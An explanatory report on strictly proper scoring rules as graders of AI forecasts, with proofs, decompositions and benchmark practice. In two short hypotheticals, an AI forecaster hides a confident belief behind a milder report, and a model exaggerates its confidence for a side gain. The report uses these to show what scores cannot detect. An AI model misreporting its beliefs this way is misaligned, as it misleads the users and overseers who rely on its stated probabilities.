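# Strictly proper scoring rules as graders of AI forecasts, and what they cannot detect

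## What it means to grade a probability forecast

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a certain bank fails within the year. A scoring rule is a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. Meteorologists devised such rules to check weather forecasts, and economists adopted them to find out what people believe, as Waghmare and Ziegel recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). AI researchers now apply the same formulas to language models, ranking them by their scores on public benchmarks and using the scores as rewards in training.

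The two most important rules for this report, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster can get its best expected score only by reporting the probability it actually believes. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note that such a rule gives forecasters reason to be careful and honest. This makes strictly proper rules an obvious choice for judging a machine whose reasoning is hard to follow. However, each score is calculated only from the reported probability and the outcome, which limits what it can reveal about the forecaster.

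### From a question to a score

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, had language models write forecasting questions from newspaper articles. One question is who will become Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. It comes with a line of background, a date, and a source of truth, which is the official announcement of the Ukrainian parliament. The answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, comes from a news report of that day. A yes/no version, which is easier to work through, is whether parliament will confirm Yulia Svyrydenko as prime minister by 17 July 2025. The wording has to be this precise. If the question were whether Ukraine would "soon" have new leadership, two honest people could disagree about the answer after the fact, so nobody could grade the forecast.

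The forecaster is the person or AI system that reports a probability. Suppose it is a language model that reads news up to 17 June, a month before the vote, the margin that Chandak and colleagues left. The cutoff is meant to keep the answer out of what the model reads, but it is hard to enforce because publishers update articles after the publication date and a search engine's ranking can reveal what happened later. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly snapshots of the news instead of live search. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, let their model search an archive, open articles and run calculations, but the archive holds only what had appeared by the date of the forecast. The model may also have learned the answer in training. A model trained on text from August 2025 would know who the prime minister is without reading any news, so researchers test a model on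 events later than its training data.

After reading, the model reports a probability of 0.7 (an invented figure). When parliament votes on 17 July, the question is resolved, meaning that its outcome is known and can be used to score the forecast. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to establish outcomes. It read the later news but never saw the forecasts, and they discarded questions it could not settle with high confidence. The second model's mistakes add noise to the scores, but the forecaster cannot influence those mistakes.

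The grader is the person or program that assigns the score. Unless stated otherwise, the grader has only the reported probability and the outcome. This is close to actual practice. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a public benchmark in which each model gives a probability and a short written rationale. The benchmark stores the rationale but scores only the probability.

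### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where people had argued for half a century about how to check forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out what a forecast would do to their score than to work out the weather, and so reported something other than what they expected. He wanted a score that nobody could play in this way. In its modern form, for a yes/no question with reported probability *p*, his score is

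Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over many questions one takes the average. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if parliament confirms Svyrydenko, and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25.

The logarithmic score goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In his 1952 paper *Rational Decisions*, reprinted as Good (1992), he proposed a method for encouraging people to estimate probabilities accurately and noted its connection with information theory. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened: ln *p* if the event happened, ln(1 − *p*) if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 therefore scores ln 0.7 = −0.357 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.204 if it does not. The best possible score is zero,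 and there is no lower limit, because a forecaster that gives probability 0 to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by keeping their model's reported probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, which makes the lowest possible score about −6.9.

| Reported probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Logarithmic score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it does not |
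|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 0.51 | 0.240 | 0.260 | −0.673 | −0.713 |
| 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.490 | −0.357 | −1.204 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.010 | −4.605 |

The scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. The penalty for a wrong 0.99 is twice the penalty for a wrong 0.7 under the Brier score and nearly four times under the logarithmic score. This difference can change which forecaster ranks higher, as when nine of ten events happen. A forecaster that gave every event 0.99 averages 0.098 on the Brier score and beats one that gave every event 0.7, which averages 0.130. On the logarithmic score they average −0.470 and −0.441, and the order reverses. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that strictly proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even on an infinite number of questions, so choosing a rule means choosing which errors matter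 more.

Signs and scales vary between papers, so careless comparisons can mislead. From here on, the Brier score runs from 0 to 1 and lower is better, while the logarithmic score is negative or zero and higher is better. Waghmare and Ziegel put a minus sign in front of the logarithm, so that lower is better for both. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every score. His example of ten forecasts, three of which preceded rain, scored 0.19, or about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale. A forecaster with no skill who said 0.3 each time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale. Ye and colleagues also add the squared errors for all possible answers, and many of their questions have more than two. On one of their test sets, a forecaster that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.771, which would be very poor on the yes/no scale. Chandak and colleagues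 use the name "Brier score" for a reward in which higher is better. Naming the right answer with probability 0.7 gets 0.91, and naming a wrong one with the same probability gets −0.49.

### What one outcome shows

If parliament had rejected Svyrydenko, the forecast of 0.7 would have scored badly, but that would not have made it wrong, because a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0 or 1. A forecaster that assigns 0.7 expects about three in ten such events not to happen, and this could have been one of them.

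A single score also cannot show which of two forecasters is better. Yang and colleagues imagine an event whose true probability is 0.6. Alice reports 0.6 and Bob reports 1. Over many such events, Alice's Brier score averages 0.24 and Bob's averages 0.40 (lower is better), so Alice does better in the long run. But on any one event, Bob has a 60% chance of beating her, because he scores 0 and she scores 0.16 whenever the event happens.

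Forecasts on more questions give better evidence about a forecaster, but that evidence builds slowly. If a forecaster correctly assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of a hundred unrelated events, about 70 will happen, and anything from 61 to 79 is within ordinary chance variation. A count of 55 would be strong evidence against the forecaster, but a count of 65 would be hardly any. Distinguishing a forecaster whose events happen 70% of the time from one whose events happen 65% of the time takes many hundreds of questions, and more if the questions are correlated, as ten questions about one election are.

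Counting correct calls, with any report above 0.5 treated as a "yes", ignores the forecaster's confidence, because 0.51 and 0.99 become the same call. Several AI benchmarks have done something similar by asking models for a single predicted outcome. Suppose 51 of a hundred events happen. A forecaster that said 0.51 each time and one that said 0.99 each time both get 51 calls right, but their average Brier scores are 0.250 and 0.480, and the second is nearly twice as bad. Alice and Bob also tie on correct calls, at 60% each. Anyone deciding how much insurance to buy, or how much of a portfolio to put at risk, needs the forecaster's confidence more than any other part of the forecast.

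### Why outcomes appeal to those who judge AI

A grader can score a probability forecast without understanding the reasoning behind it or having any skill in forecasting, because the grader knows the outcome. This is useful when an AI system knows more than its supervisor or has read more, since the usual method of having someone who knows the subject read the answer then stops working. Suppose a model goes through ten thousand shipping records and reports a 0.7 chance that a port will reopen by Friday. Its supervisor could not check that analysis in a month, but can see on Friday whether the port has reopened.

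Chandak and colleagues make a version of this argument for training. Forecasting is hard for people too, so good worked examples for a model to imitate are scarce, but a model can learn from the outcome alone. Turtel and colleagues, of the company Lightning Rod Labs, go further and describe the passage of time as a source of free supervision. They contrast it with using a second language model to judge the first. Such a judge re-reads information the forecaster already had, and its biases pass into the reward. A resolved event adds information that nobody had when the forecast was made.

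Producing usable forecasting questions takes work. Chandak and colleagues generated about 745,000 candidate questions from their articles and kept 52,183 (7%) after removing those that were invalid, gave away the answer, or were unsuitable for other reasons. Waiting for new events is slow, so developers mostly train on past events that the model has not yet heard of. Grading without looking at the reasoning also means that bad reasoning sometimes gets full marks. Chandak and colleagues avoid yes/no questions because, they argue, a model that reasons badly still has about an even chance of answering them correctly, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning.

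### What stays out of sight

A score depends only on the reported number and the outcome. Three forecasters might all report 0.7 on the Ukrainian question for different reasons. One has read the news carefully and believes the probability is 0.7. Another has copied the price from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens. The third has found a leaked letter that makes it 95% sure, but reports 0.7 anyway. Parliament votes, and all three score 0.09.

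Strict properness does apply to the forecaster with the letter. If it does this regularly and its 95% is well calibrated, its Brier score will average 0.110, compared with 0.048 if it had reported honestly. But the grader sees only the 0.110, which looks very good compared with the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. The grader could notice the difference only if it knew what the forecaster knew, and it relies on outcomes because it lacks that knowledge.

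Even an honest forecaster can fall short, and the score alone does not show why. Ye and colleagues divide an AI forecaster's expected shortfall into an information gap, which comes from evidence in the archive that the model failed to find, and a reporting gap, which comes from reporting a probability that its own evidence does not support. To see which gap their improvement had reduced, they had to run extra experiments that swapped which model gathered the evidence and which read it. Strictly proper scoring rules also guarantee honesty only if the forecaster aims only for the best expected score. A contest with a single prize breaks that assumption, and grading a forecaster against its rivals or letting it influence the event can break it in other ways.

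Several kinds of evidence bear on how much this matters. A proof shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether any real forecaster meets them. Laboratory experiments and tournaments show how people respond to a scoring rule at the stakes the organisers could afford. In training experiments, researchers reward a model with its score and then test it on new questions. Turtel and colleagues, for example, trained a model on 5,120 questions and tested it on 500 more of their own and 293 from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Such a test can show that the forecasts improved, but it seldom shows whether the model became better informed or only more careful with its numbers. Public records such as Prophet Arena's, with 1,367 resolved events in its first report, come closest to real use because nobody knew the answers when the models made their forecasts. They can show how good the reported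 probabilities were, but not whether the models could have reported better ones.

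## Proofs that honest probabilities earn the best expected score

A forecaster cannot know its score in advance, but it can work out what score to expect from each probability it might report. Let *b* be the probability the forecaster believes and *p* the probability it reports. As far as the forecaster can tell, the event happens with probability *b*, so

expected score = *b* × (score for *p* if the event happens) + (1 − *b*) × (score for *p* if it does not)

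A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster that believes the probability is *b* always gets a better expected score by reporting *p* = *b* than by reporting anything else. A rule is merely proper if no report beats the honest one but others may tie with it. Counting correct calls is proper only in this weaker sense, since a forecaster that believes 0.7 gets the same expected score by reporting 0.51 or 0.99. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of properness, in 1956.

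### The two proofs

For the Brier score, where lower is better, the expected score is *b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*². Multiplying out gives *b* − 2*bp* + *p*², which is the same as

expected Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) + (*p* − *b*)²

The first term does not depend on the report. The second is zero when *p* = *b* and positive otherwise, so only the honest report earns the best expected score.

The expected logarithmic score, where higher is better, is *b* ln *p* + (1 − *b*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope with respect to the report *p* is (*b* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is positive when *p* is below the belief *b* and negative when *p* is above it. The expected score is therefore highest only when *p* = *b*.

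The table shows both results for a forecaster that believes the probability is 0.7. The last column gives the absolute error, |*p* − *y*|, the distance between the report and the outcome.

| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.210 | −0.611 | 0.420 |
| 0.90 | 0.250 | −0.765 | 0.340 |
| 0.99 | 0.294 | −1.389 | 0.304 |

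If a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.7 but reports 0.9, its expected Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.25 and its expected logarithmic score falls from −0.611 to −0.765. Both changes are for the worse. Absolute error is not proper, although it resembles the Brier score. For a belief *b* and a report *p*, the expected absolute error is *b* + *p*(1 − 2*b*). This is a straight line in *p*, so the best report is 1 if the forecaster thinks the event more likely than not, and 0 if it thinks the event less likely.

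### What a false report costs

Subtracting the honest forecaster's expected score gives the price of misreporting. Under the Brier score it is the squared distance (*p* − *b*)², or 0.04 for the forecaster that believes 0.7 and says 0.9. Under the logarithmic score it is

*b* ln(*b*/*p*) + (1 − *b*) ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *p*))

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the example it comes to 0.154.

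The squared distance is the same in both directions, so a forecaster whose honest probability is 0.7 faces the same expected penalty for reporting 0.5 as for reporting 0.9. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is not symmetric. It gives an expected penalty of 0.082 for reporting 0.5, about half the penalty for reporting 0.9. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1971 result by the statistician Leonard Savage that, for yes/no events, any proper rule with a symmetric penalty must be a version of the Brier score.

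The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most near 0 and 1. Suppose one forecaster believes 0.01 and reports 0.001, and another believes 0.5 and reports 0.491. Both are off by 0.009, so each loses 0.00008 on the Brier score. On the logarithmic score, the first loses 0.014 and the second 0.00016, nearly ninety times less, because the first has understated the odds tenfold and the second has hardly changed them.

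Under both rules, a small misreport worsens the expected score only slightly. A forecaster that believes 0.7 and reports 0.72 worsens its expected Brier score by 0.0004 and its expected logarithmic score by about 0.001. The definition of strict propriety requires the honest report to have the best expected score, but it sets no minimum margin.

### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

One picture covers both proofs and extends to every other strictly proper rule. It uses the negative of the Brier score, so that higher is better.

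Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster with belief *b* has an expected score of −*b*(1 − *b*). Plotted against *b*, this is a curve that is zero at both ends and falls to −0.25 in the middle. If the forecaster always reports 0.9 instead, the plot is a straight line from −0.81 at *b* = 0 to −0.01 at *b* = 1, because the expected score is an average of those two fixed scores, weighted by the belief. The line touches the curve at *b* = 0.9, where the report is honest, and lies below it everywhere else. At a belief of 0.7, for example, the line is at −0.25 and the curve is at −0.21, so the false report lowers the expected score by 0.04.

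If honesty is always best, the curve must be the upper edge of all such lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex, meaning that it bends upwards. The argument also runs the other way. Take any strictly convex curve *G* and score each report *p* by the tangent at *p*, reading off its height at the two ends:

score if the event happens = *G*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*G*′(*p*)

score if it does not = *G*(*p*) − *pG*′(*p*)

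where *G*′ is the slope. A tangent to a strictly convex curve touches it at one point and lies below it elsewhere, so a forecaster with belief *b* gets the full *G*(*b*) only by reporting *b*. Putting *b* ln *b* + (1 − *b*) ln(1 − *b*) in place of *G* produces the logarithmic score. That curve is Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, with its sign reversed.

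McCarthy stated this result in 1956 for events with finitely many outcomes but gave no proof. Savage worked on it in 1971, and that year Hendrickson and Buehler used convex analysis to generalize it in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*. Gneiting and Raftery's version covers forecasts of almost any quantity and allows infinitely bad scores, which the logarithmic score can give.

There are therefore infinitely many strictly proper rules, one for each strictly convex curve, except that a curve with corners allows more than one. The theorem also explains why counting correct calls is not strictly proper. The curve for that rule is the larger of *b* and 1 − *b*, a V with straight arms. All reports on the same arm share one tangent, so they earn the same expected score.

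Convexity gives a forecaster a reason to look for evidence as well as to be honest. Suppose it assigns an event a probability of 0.7 but could read a document that would move its forecast to 0.9 with probability two thirds and to 0.3 with probability one third. These forecasts average 0.7, as they must if 0.7 was a sensible belief. Without the document, it expects a Brier score of 0.21. If it reads the document, its expected score will be 0.09 two thirds of the time and 0.21 otherwise, which improves the average to 0.13. On any strictly convex curve, evidence that might change the forecast improves the expected score, though perhaps not by enough to justify the effort of reading it.

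### A score as an average over decisions

The curve shows that a rule is proper, but it is little help in choosing a rule. A second description, which Gneiting and Raftery trace to Mark Schervish's 1989 work, is more useful for that.

A town can put up a flood barrier for €100,000, and a flood without the barrier would do €1 million of damage. The town should put up the barrier when the probability of a flood is above 0.1. Another user of the same forecast, with a more expensive barrier or less to lose, might act only above 0.6. We call this threshold *c* and choose units so that acting when no flood comes costs *c* and failing to act before a flood costs 1 − *c*.

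Suppose many users with different thresholds act on the same reported probability *p*. If the flood comes, each user whose threshold *c* is above *p* has failed to act and loses 1 − *c*. If it does not come, each user whose threshold is below *p* has acted unnecessarily and loses *c*. With thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total loss is (1 − *p*)²/2 after a flood and *p*²/2 otherwise, which is half the Brier score. Weighting each threshold by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) instead gives a total loss of −ln *p* after a flood and −ln(1 − *p*) otherwise, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

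No user can expect to do better than by acting on an honest forecast, so every such mixture is proper. It is strictly proper if every range of thresholds has some weight. If no user had a threshold between 0.6 and 0.8, a forecaster that believed 0.7 could report 0.75 without changing any user's decision or its own score.

Under the logarithmic score, a threshold of 0.01 has about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5, while under the Brier score the two count the same. The logarithmic score therefore suits someone who must act on small chances of disaster, and the Brier score suits someone whose decisions mostly depend on middling probabilities. Other weights give other rules. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five strictly proper rules as rewards for training the same language model: the Brier, logarithmic and spherical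 scores, a rule that puts most of the weight on low thresholds, and one that concentrates it around 0.5. The resulting forecasters behaved somewhat differently. The models trained on the Brier and logarithmic scores each did best on the score used to train them, though by small margins.

### Where the two scores disagree

A forecaster that always knows the true probabilities scores best in the long run under any strictly proper rule. The ranking of imperfect forecasters can depend on the rule, as it did in the earlier example where nine events in ten happened. A more extreme example shows whose decisions each ranking suits. Suppose 97 of 100 events happen, and one forecaster always says 0.9999 and another always says 0.85.

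| Constant report | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score | Average logarithmic score with reports limited to 0.001–0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.030 | −0.276 | −0.208 |
| 0.85 | 0.044 | −0.215 | −0.215 |

The first forecaster has the better Brier score but the worse logarithmic score. The Brier score depends on the distance between the report and the actual frequency of 0.97, which is only 0.03 for the first forecaster and 0.12 for its rival. But the first forecaster put the failure rate at one in ten thousand when it was three in a hundred, and those three failures account for nearly all of its logarithmic score of −0.276. It would have misled a user who needed to be 99% sure before relying on something, while the second forecaster would have wrongly deterred a user who needed to be only 90% sure.

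The last column clips reports to between 0.001 and 0.999, as Turtel and colleagues do. In this example, clipping reverses the order again, because the 0.9999 becomes 0.999 and the penalty for each of its three failures falls from 9.2 to 6.9. The clipped rule is still proper, but it is no longer strictly proper for beliefs beyond the limits, because a forecaster that believes the probability is 0.0001 gets the same score for reporting 0.0001, 0.001 or 0. This hardly matters for questions about elections, but is quite important for rare disasters, where one chance in a thousand and one in a million can call for very different precautions.

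One practical argument for accepting that loss is that graders sometimes record the wrong outcome. If a forecaster gave 0.9999 to an event that happened, but the grader recorded a "no", the forecaster would lose 9.2 on the logarithmic score, about as much as it would lose by answering 0.5 to thirteen questions. On the Brier score, it would lose at most 1.

When a question has three or more possible answers, the logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the correct answer, whereas the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the rest. Suppose candidate A wins an election. One forecaster gave A 0.5, B 0.5 and C nothing, and another gave A 0.5 and the others 0.25 each. They get the same logarithmic score, but their Brier scores, summed over the three candidates, are 0.5 for the first and 0.375 for the second, where lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery quote the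 statistician José Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true answer should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. They find this debatable, and note that atmospheric scientists have wanted the opposite, with credit for forecasts that put high probability close to the value that occurred.

### Changes that keep a rule strictly proper

Graders usually rescale scores, compare them with a rival's, or give some questions more weight. Multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, does not change which report has the best expected score. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* treats two rules that differ only in these ways as equivalent. A grader may also give an important question double weight, provided it fixes the weight before anyone knows the answer.

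The added amount can even depend on what other forecasters reported. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme by Kilgour and Gerchak that gives each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.7 and its one rival reports 0.6. By the forecaster's own estimate, the rival's expected Brier score is 0.22. An honest report gives an expected difference of 0.21 − 0.22 = −0.01, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.25 − 0.22 = 0.03, which is still worse by 0.04. If the rival is better informed, its expected score will differ from 0.22, but the forecaster's own report cannot change it. Honesty is therefore best for a forecaster who wants the best expected difference, but when only the best total wins a prize, forecasters have reason to exaggerate.

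### Weights that depend on the outcome

Multiplying is riskier than adding. Suppose a weather service considers a missed storm worse than a false alarm, and triples the score whenever a storm comes. A forecaster that believes 0.7 now gives the "yes" side a weight of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and the "no" side 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. It faces the same choice as a forecaster under the ordinary rule with a belief of 2.1/(2.1 + 0.3) = 0.875, so it should report 0.875. In general, with weights *w*₁ for yes and *w*₀ for no,

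best report = *bw*₁ / (*bw*₁ + (1 − *b*)*w*₀)

and this holds for every strictly proper rule, since the weights act on the belief and not on the formula for the score.

This mistake is easy to make in machine learning, where developers often give more weight to the rarer answer. In Turtel and colleagues' training questions, 27% of the answers were "yes". A developer who weighted the two answers so that they counted equally overall would teach a model with a belief of 0.27 to report 0.5. Anyone who knows the weights can undo the distortion. A report of 0.875, for example, has odds of 7 to 1, and dividing by 3 gives 7 to 3, the odds for 0.7. But a user who reads the report as a probability would be misled. The weather service would do better to weight the outcomes equally and put more weight on low thresholds, which makes the score more sensitive to small probabilities of a storm and leaves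 the best report at 0.7.

Dividing scores can also introduce outcome weights. Witkowski and colleagues warn against splitting a prize by dividing each forecaster's score by the sum of all scores, because that sum may differ between a "yes" and a "no". GRPO, a training method that compares several answers to one prompt, can raise a similar problem when it divides rewards by their spread, and Turtel and colleagues left that step out.

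Meteorologists met the problem decades ago in the skill score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast such as the local climate record. For the Brier score, it is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the reference's. Suppose the reference gives rain a probability of 0.3. Its Brier score is 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it does not, so dividing by it makes errors on a dry day count more than five times as much as errors on a wet one. On a single day, a forecaster that believes 0.5 would get its best expected skill score by reporting about 0.16. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper for this reason. They also cite Allan Murphy, who showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Over many days the reference's average score hardly varies, so dividing by it is nearly the same as dividing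 by a constant, which leaves honest reporting optimal.

### The Brier Index

In 2026 something very similar happened on ForecastBench, a public benchmark that compares AI forecasters with people. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, wanted a number that readers could grasp more easily than a Brier score, whose units are squared probabilities. They proposed

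Brier Index = (1 − √(Brier score)) × 100%

A perfect forecaster gets 100% and one that always says 50% gets 50%. Superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, had a Brier score of 0.086, which converts to an index of 70.6%. A forecaster would get the same index by giving 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that did not. The index is not the percentage of questions they got right.

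The announcement said that the index was strictly proper because a better Brier score always gives a better index. Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out that this does not follow, and Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew the claim in an addendum of 5 March 2026. Taking square roots preserves the order of two known scores but can change the order of two expected scores, because the average of square roots is not the square root of the average.

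With a single question the failure is complete. The square root of (*p* − *y*)² is the absolute error, so the best report is 0 or 1. To see how the problem shrinks, Kučinskas and colleagues took independent questions that each have a true probability of 70%, and found that with ten questions the best report was already very close to the truth. Working out the expected index directly gives the following reports:

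| Number of independent questions | Report that maximizes the expected Brier Index (belief 0.7) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.70 |

The reason is the same as for Murphy's skill scores. Over many questions a forecaster's average Brier score settles near its expected value, and over a narrow range the square root is almost a straight line. This requires independent questions. If ten questions depended on the same election and were certain to resolve the same way, they would work like one question, and the best report on each would again be 1. Kučinskas and colleagues accept that many questions are related, but reply that ForecastBench covers many subjects and time horizons and tests each model on hundreds of questions. That seems a good answer for the benchmark, but not for someone who applies the index to a dozen questions about one war.

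The correction did not change the ForecastBench rankings, because the benchmark averages the Brier scores before taking the square root. Taking the root of each question's score before averaging would have ranked the forecasters by mean absolute error, which can produce a different order. The new scale did change the headline estimate of when AI would match the superforecasters. Kučinskas and colleagues had fitted a straight line to the best models' Brier scores and got March 2027. A straight line fitted to the same models' Brier Indexes, computed from the same forecasts, gave May 2027.

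### What the proofs assume

All of these results hold whether or not the forecaster's belief is accurate. Even a badly informed forecaster gets the best expected score, calculated from its own beliefs, by reporting what it believes. The proofs do depend on three other assumptions.

The proofs assume that the forecaster maximizes its expected score. A risk-averse person whose score is paid out in money does not. If the payment is 1 minus the Brier score and the person values money by its square root, someone who believes 0.7 should report about 0.65, which narrows the gap between the good outcome and the bad one. The Brier Index on a few questions has the opposite effect and favours gambling. For a language model, whether the assumption holds depends on what its training has produced, and no theorem about scoring rules can establish that.

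The forecaster must also have no other stake in what it reports. Even a small stake matters, because a small lie barely lowers the expected score. Suppose a model gains from sounding confident that a project will succeed, and this gain rises evenly by 0.2 Brier points as the report goes from 0 to 1. If the model believes 0.7, its best report is 0.8, because it gains 0.02 from the higher report and loses only 0.01 in expected score. Making the score count for more relative to the stake reduces the exaggeration but never removes it entirely.

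Finally, the forecaster must be unable to affect the outcome. Both proofs hold the belief *b* fixed while the report *p* varies. This assumption fails if, for example, a published warning that a bank will collapse starts a run on the bank.

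## How a Brier score divides into calibration, resolution and uncertainty

Two forecasters can have the same average Brier score for opposite reasons. One may know a lot and put badly chosen numbers on it, while the other knows less but reports it accurately. In 1973 Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who studied skill scores, found a way to divide the average score so that this difference shows:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

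Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. Resolution is higher when the forecaster has separated events that mostly happen from events that mostly do not. The uncertainty term depends only on how often the events happened overall. Murphy called calibration error "reliability", which is confusing because a higher value is worse. Some psychologists call resolution "discrimination".

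### Deriving the three terms

Put all the questions that received the same probability into one group. If the report in a group is *p* and a fraction *f* of its events happened, the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, with *f* in place of the belief *b*, gives the group's average score:

*f*(1 − *f*) + (*p* − *f*)²

Now average over the groups, giving each a weight equal to its share of the questions. The average of (*p* − *f*)² is the calibration error. To deal with the rest, let *o* be the overall frequency of the events. The average of *f* is *o*, and the average of *f*² is *o*² plus the variance of *f*, so

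average of *f*(1 − *f*) = *o*(1 − *o*) − average of (*f* − *o*)²

The term *o*(1 − *o*) is the uncertainty, and the average of (*f* − *o*)² is the resolution.

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions and uses only two probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2.

| Report | Questions | Events that happened | Frequency | Squared gap from report | Squared gap from overall frequency (0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
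| 0.8 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.0625 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0625 |

Each group has half the weight, so the calibration error is 0.005 and the resolution is 0.0625. Since 45 of the 100 events happened, the uncertainty term is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The score is 0.005 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.19. Averaging the scores of the individual questions gives the same result. The forecast was 0.2 away from the outcome on 75 questions, scoring 0.04 on each, and 0.8 away on the other 25, scoring 0.64 on each, which averages 0.19.

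Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gets the same terms by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts on the same questions. The original forecasts score 0.19. Replacing each forecast with the observed frequency in its group, so that 0.8 becomes 0.7, gives 0.185. Forecasting 0.45 for every question gives 0.2475. The calibration error is 0.19 − 0.185, the amount added to the score by reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 for one group. Resolution is 0.2475 − 0.185, the improvement over a constant forecast made possible by how the forecaster sorted the questions.

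### Calibration without knowledge

The forecaster that always predicts 0.45 is perfectly calibrated, because 45% of the events happened. It has no resolution, because it puts every question in the same group, and its score of 0.2475 is much worse than 0.19. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about the particular questions.

A forecaster does not need to know the overall frequency in advance to become well calibrated. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) recalls a theorem, published by Foster and Rakesh Vohra in 1998, that a forecaster can guarantee its calibration error shrinks to zero over a long enough sequence, whatever the outcomes. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) concludes that a test for expertise should use the Brier score and not the calibration error.

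Resolution alone is not enough for a good score either. In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman (2018) compared four forecasting systems on 76 questions about world events. The questions came from a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Merkle and Hartman added the squared errors over all possible answers, so their figures are higher than those above.

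| System | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.607 | 0.353 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 0.597 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.573 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0.553 | 0.349 |

System 2 had the best overall score, although System 1 had the best resolution and System 4 had the best calibration. System 4 came third and System 1 came last. System 1 may still be the most promising one to improve, because correcting miscalibrated forecasts is usually easier than finding new information. However, the correction has to work on new questions, and the calibration error is calculated from old ones.

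### The same division for other scores

The Brier score is not special in having these three parts. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg showed in the early 1980s that any proper score for yes/no questions divides in a similar way. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the result to questions with any finite number of answers, and admits that he learned of theirs only while writing his paper. With the sign chosen so that lower is better, his formula is

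expected score = *e*(*o*) − average of *d*(*o*, *f*) + average of *d*(*p*, *f*)

Here *d*(*p*, *f*) is how much reporting *p* instead of the right probability *f* worsens the expected score, as worked out in the previous section. *e*(*o*) is the expected score from reporting *o* when the events happen with frequency *o*. For the Brier score, the formula reduces to Murphy's.

For the logarithmic score, *d* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and *e* is Shannon's entropy. In the 100-question example, the calibration error is 0.0141, the resolution is 0.1325 and the uncertainty is 0.6881. Calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.5697, so the average logarithmic score is −0.5697. Calibration error is a similarly small share of the total under both rules in this example.

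Foster and Hart prove that if a forecaster's calibration error approaches zero under the Brier score, it also approaches zero under every other proper score with bounded values. Their proof excludes the logarithmic score, which is unbounded. A comparison of resolution under one proper score, however, may not hold under another. They construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts, one of which does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but worse under the spherical score, which is also strictly proper.

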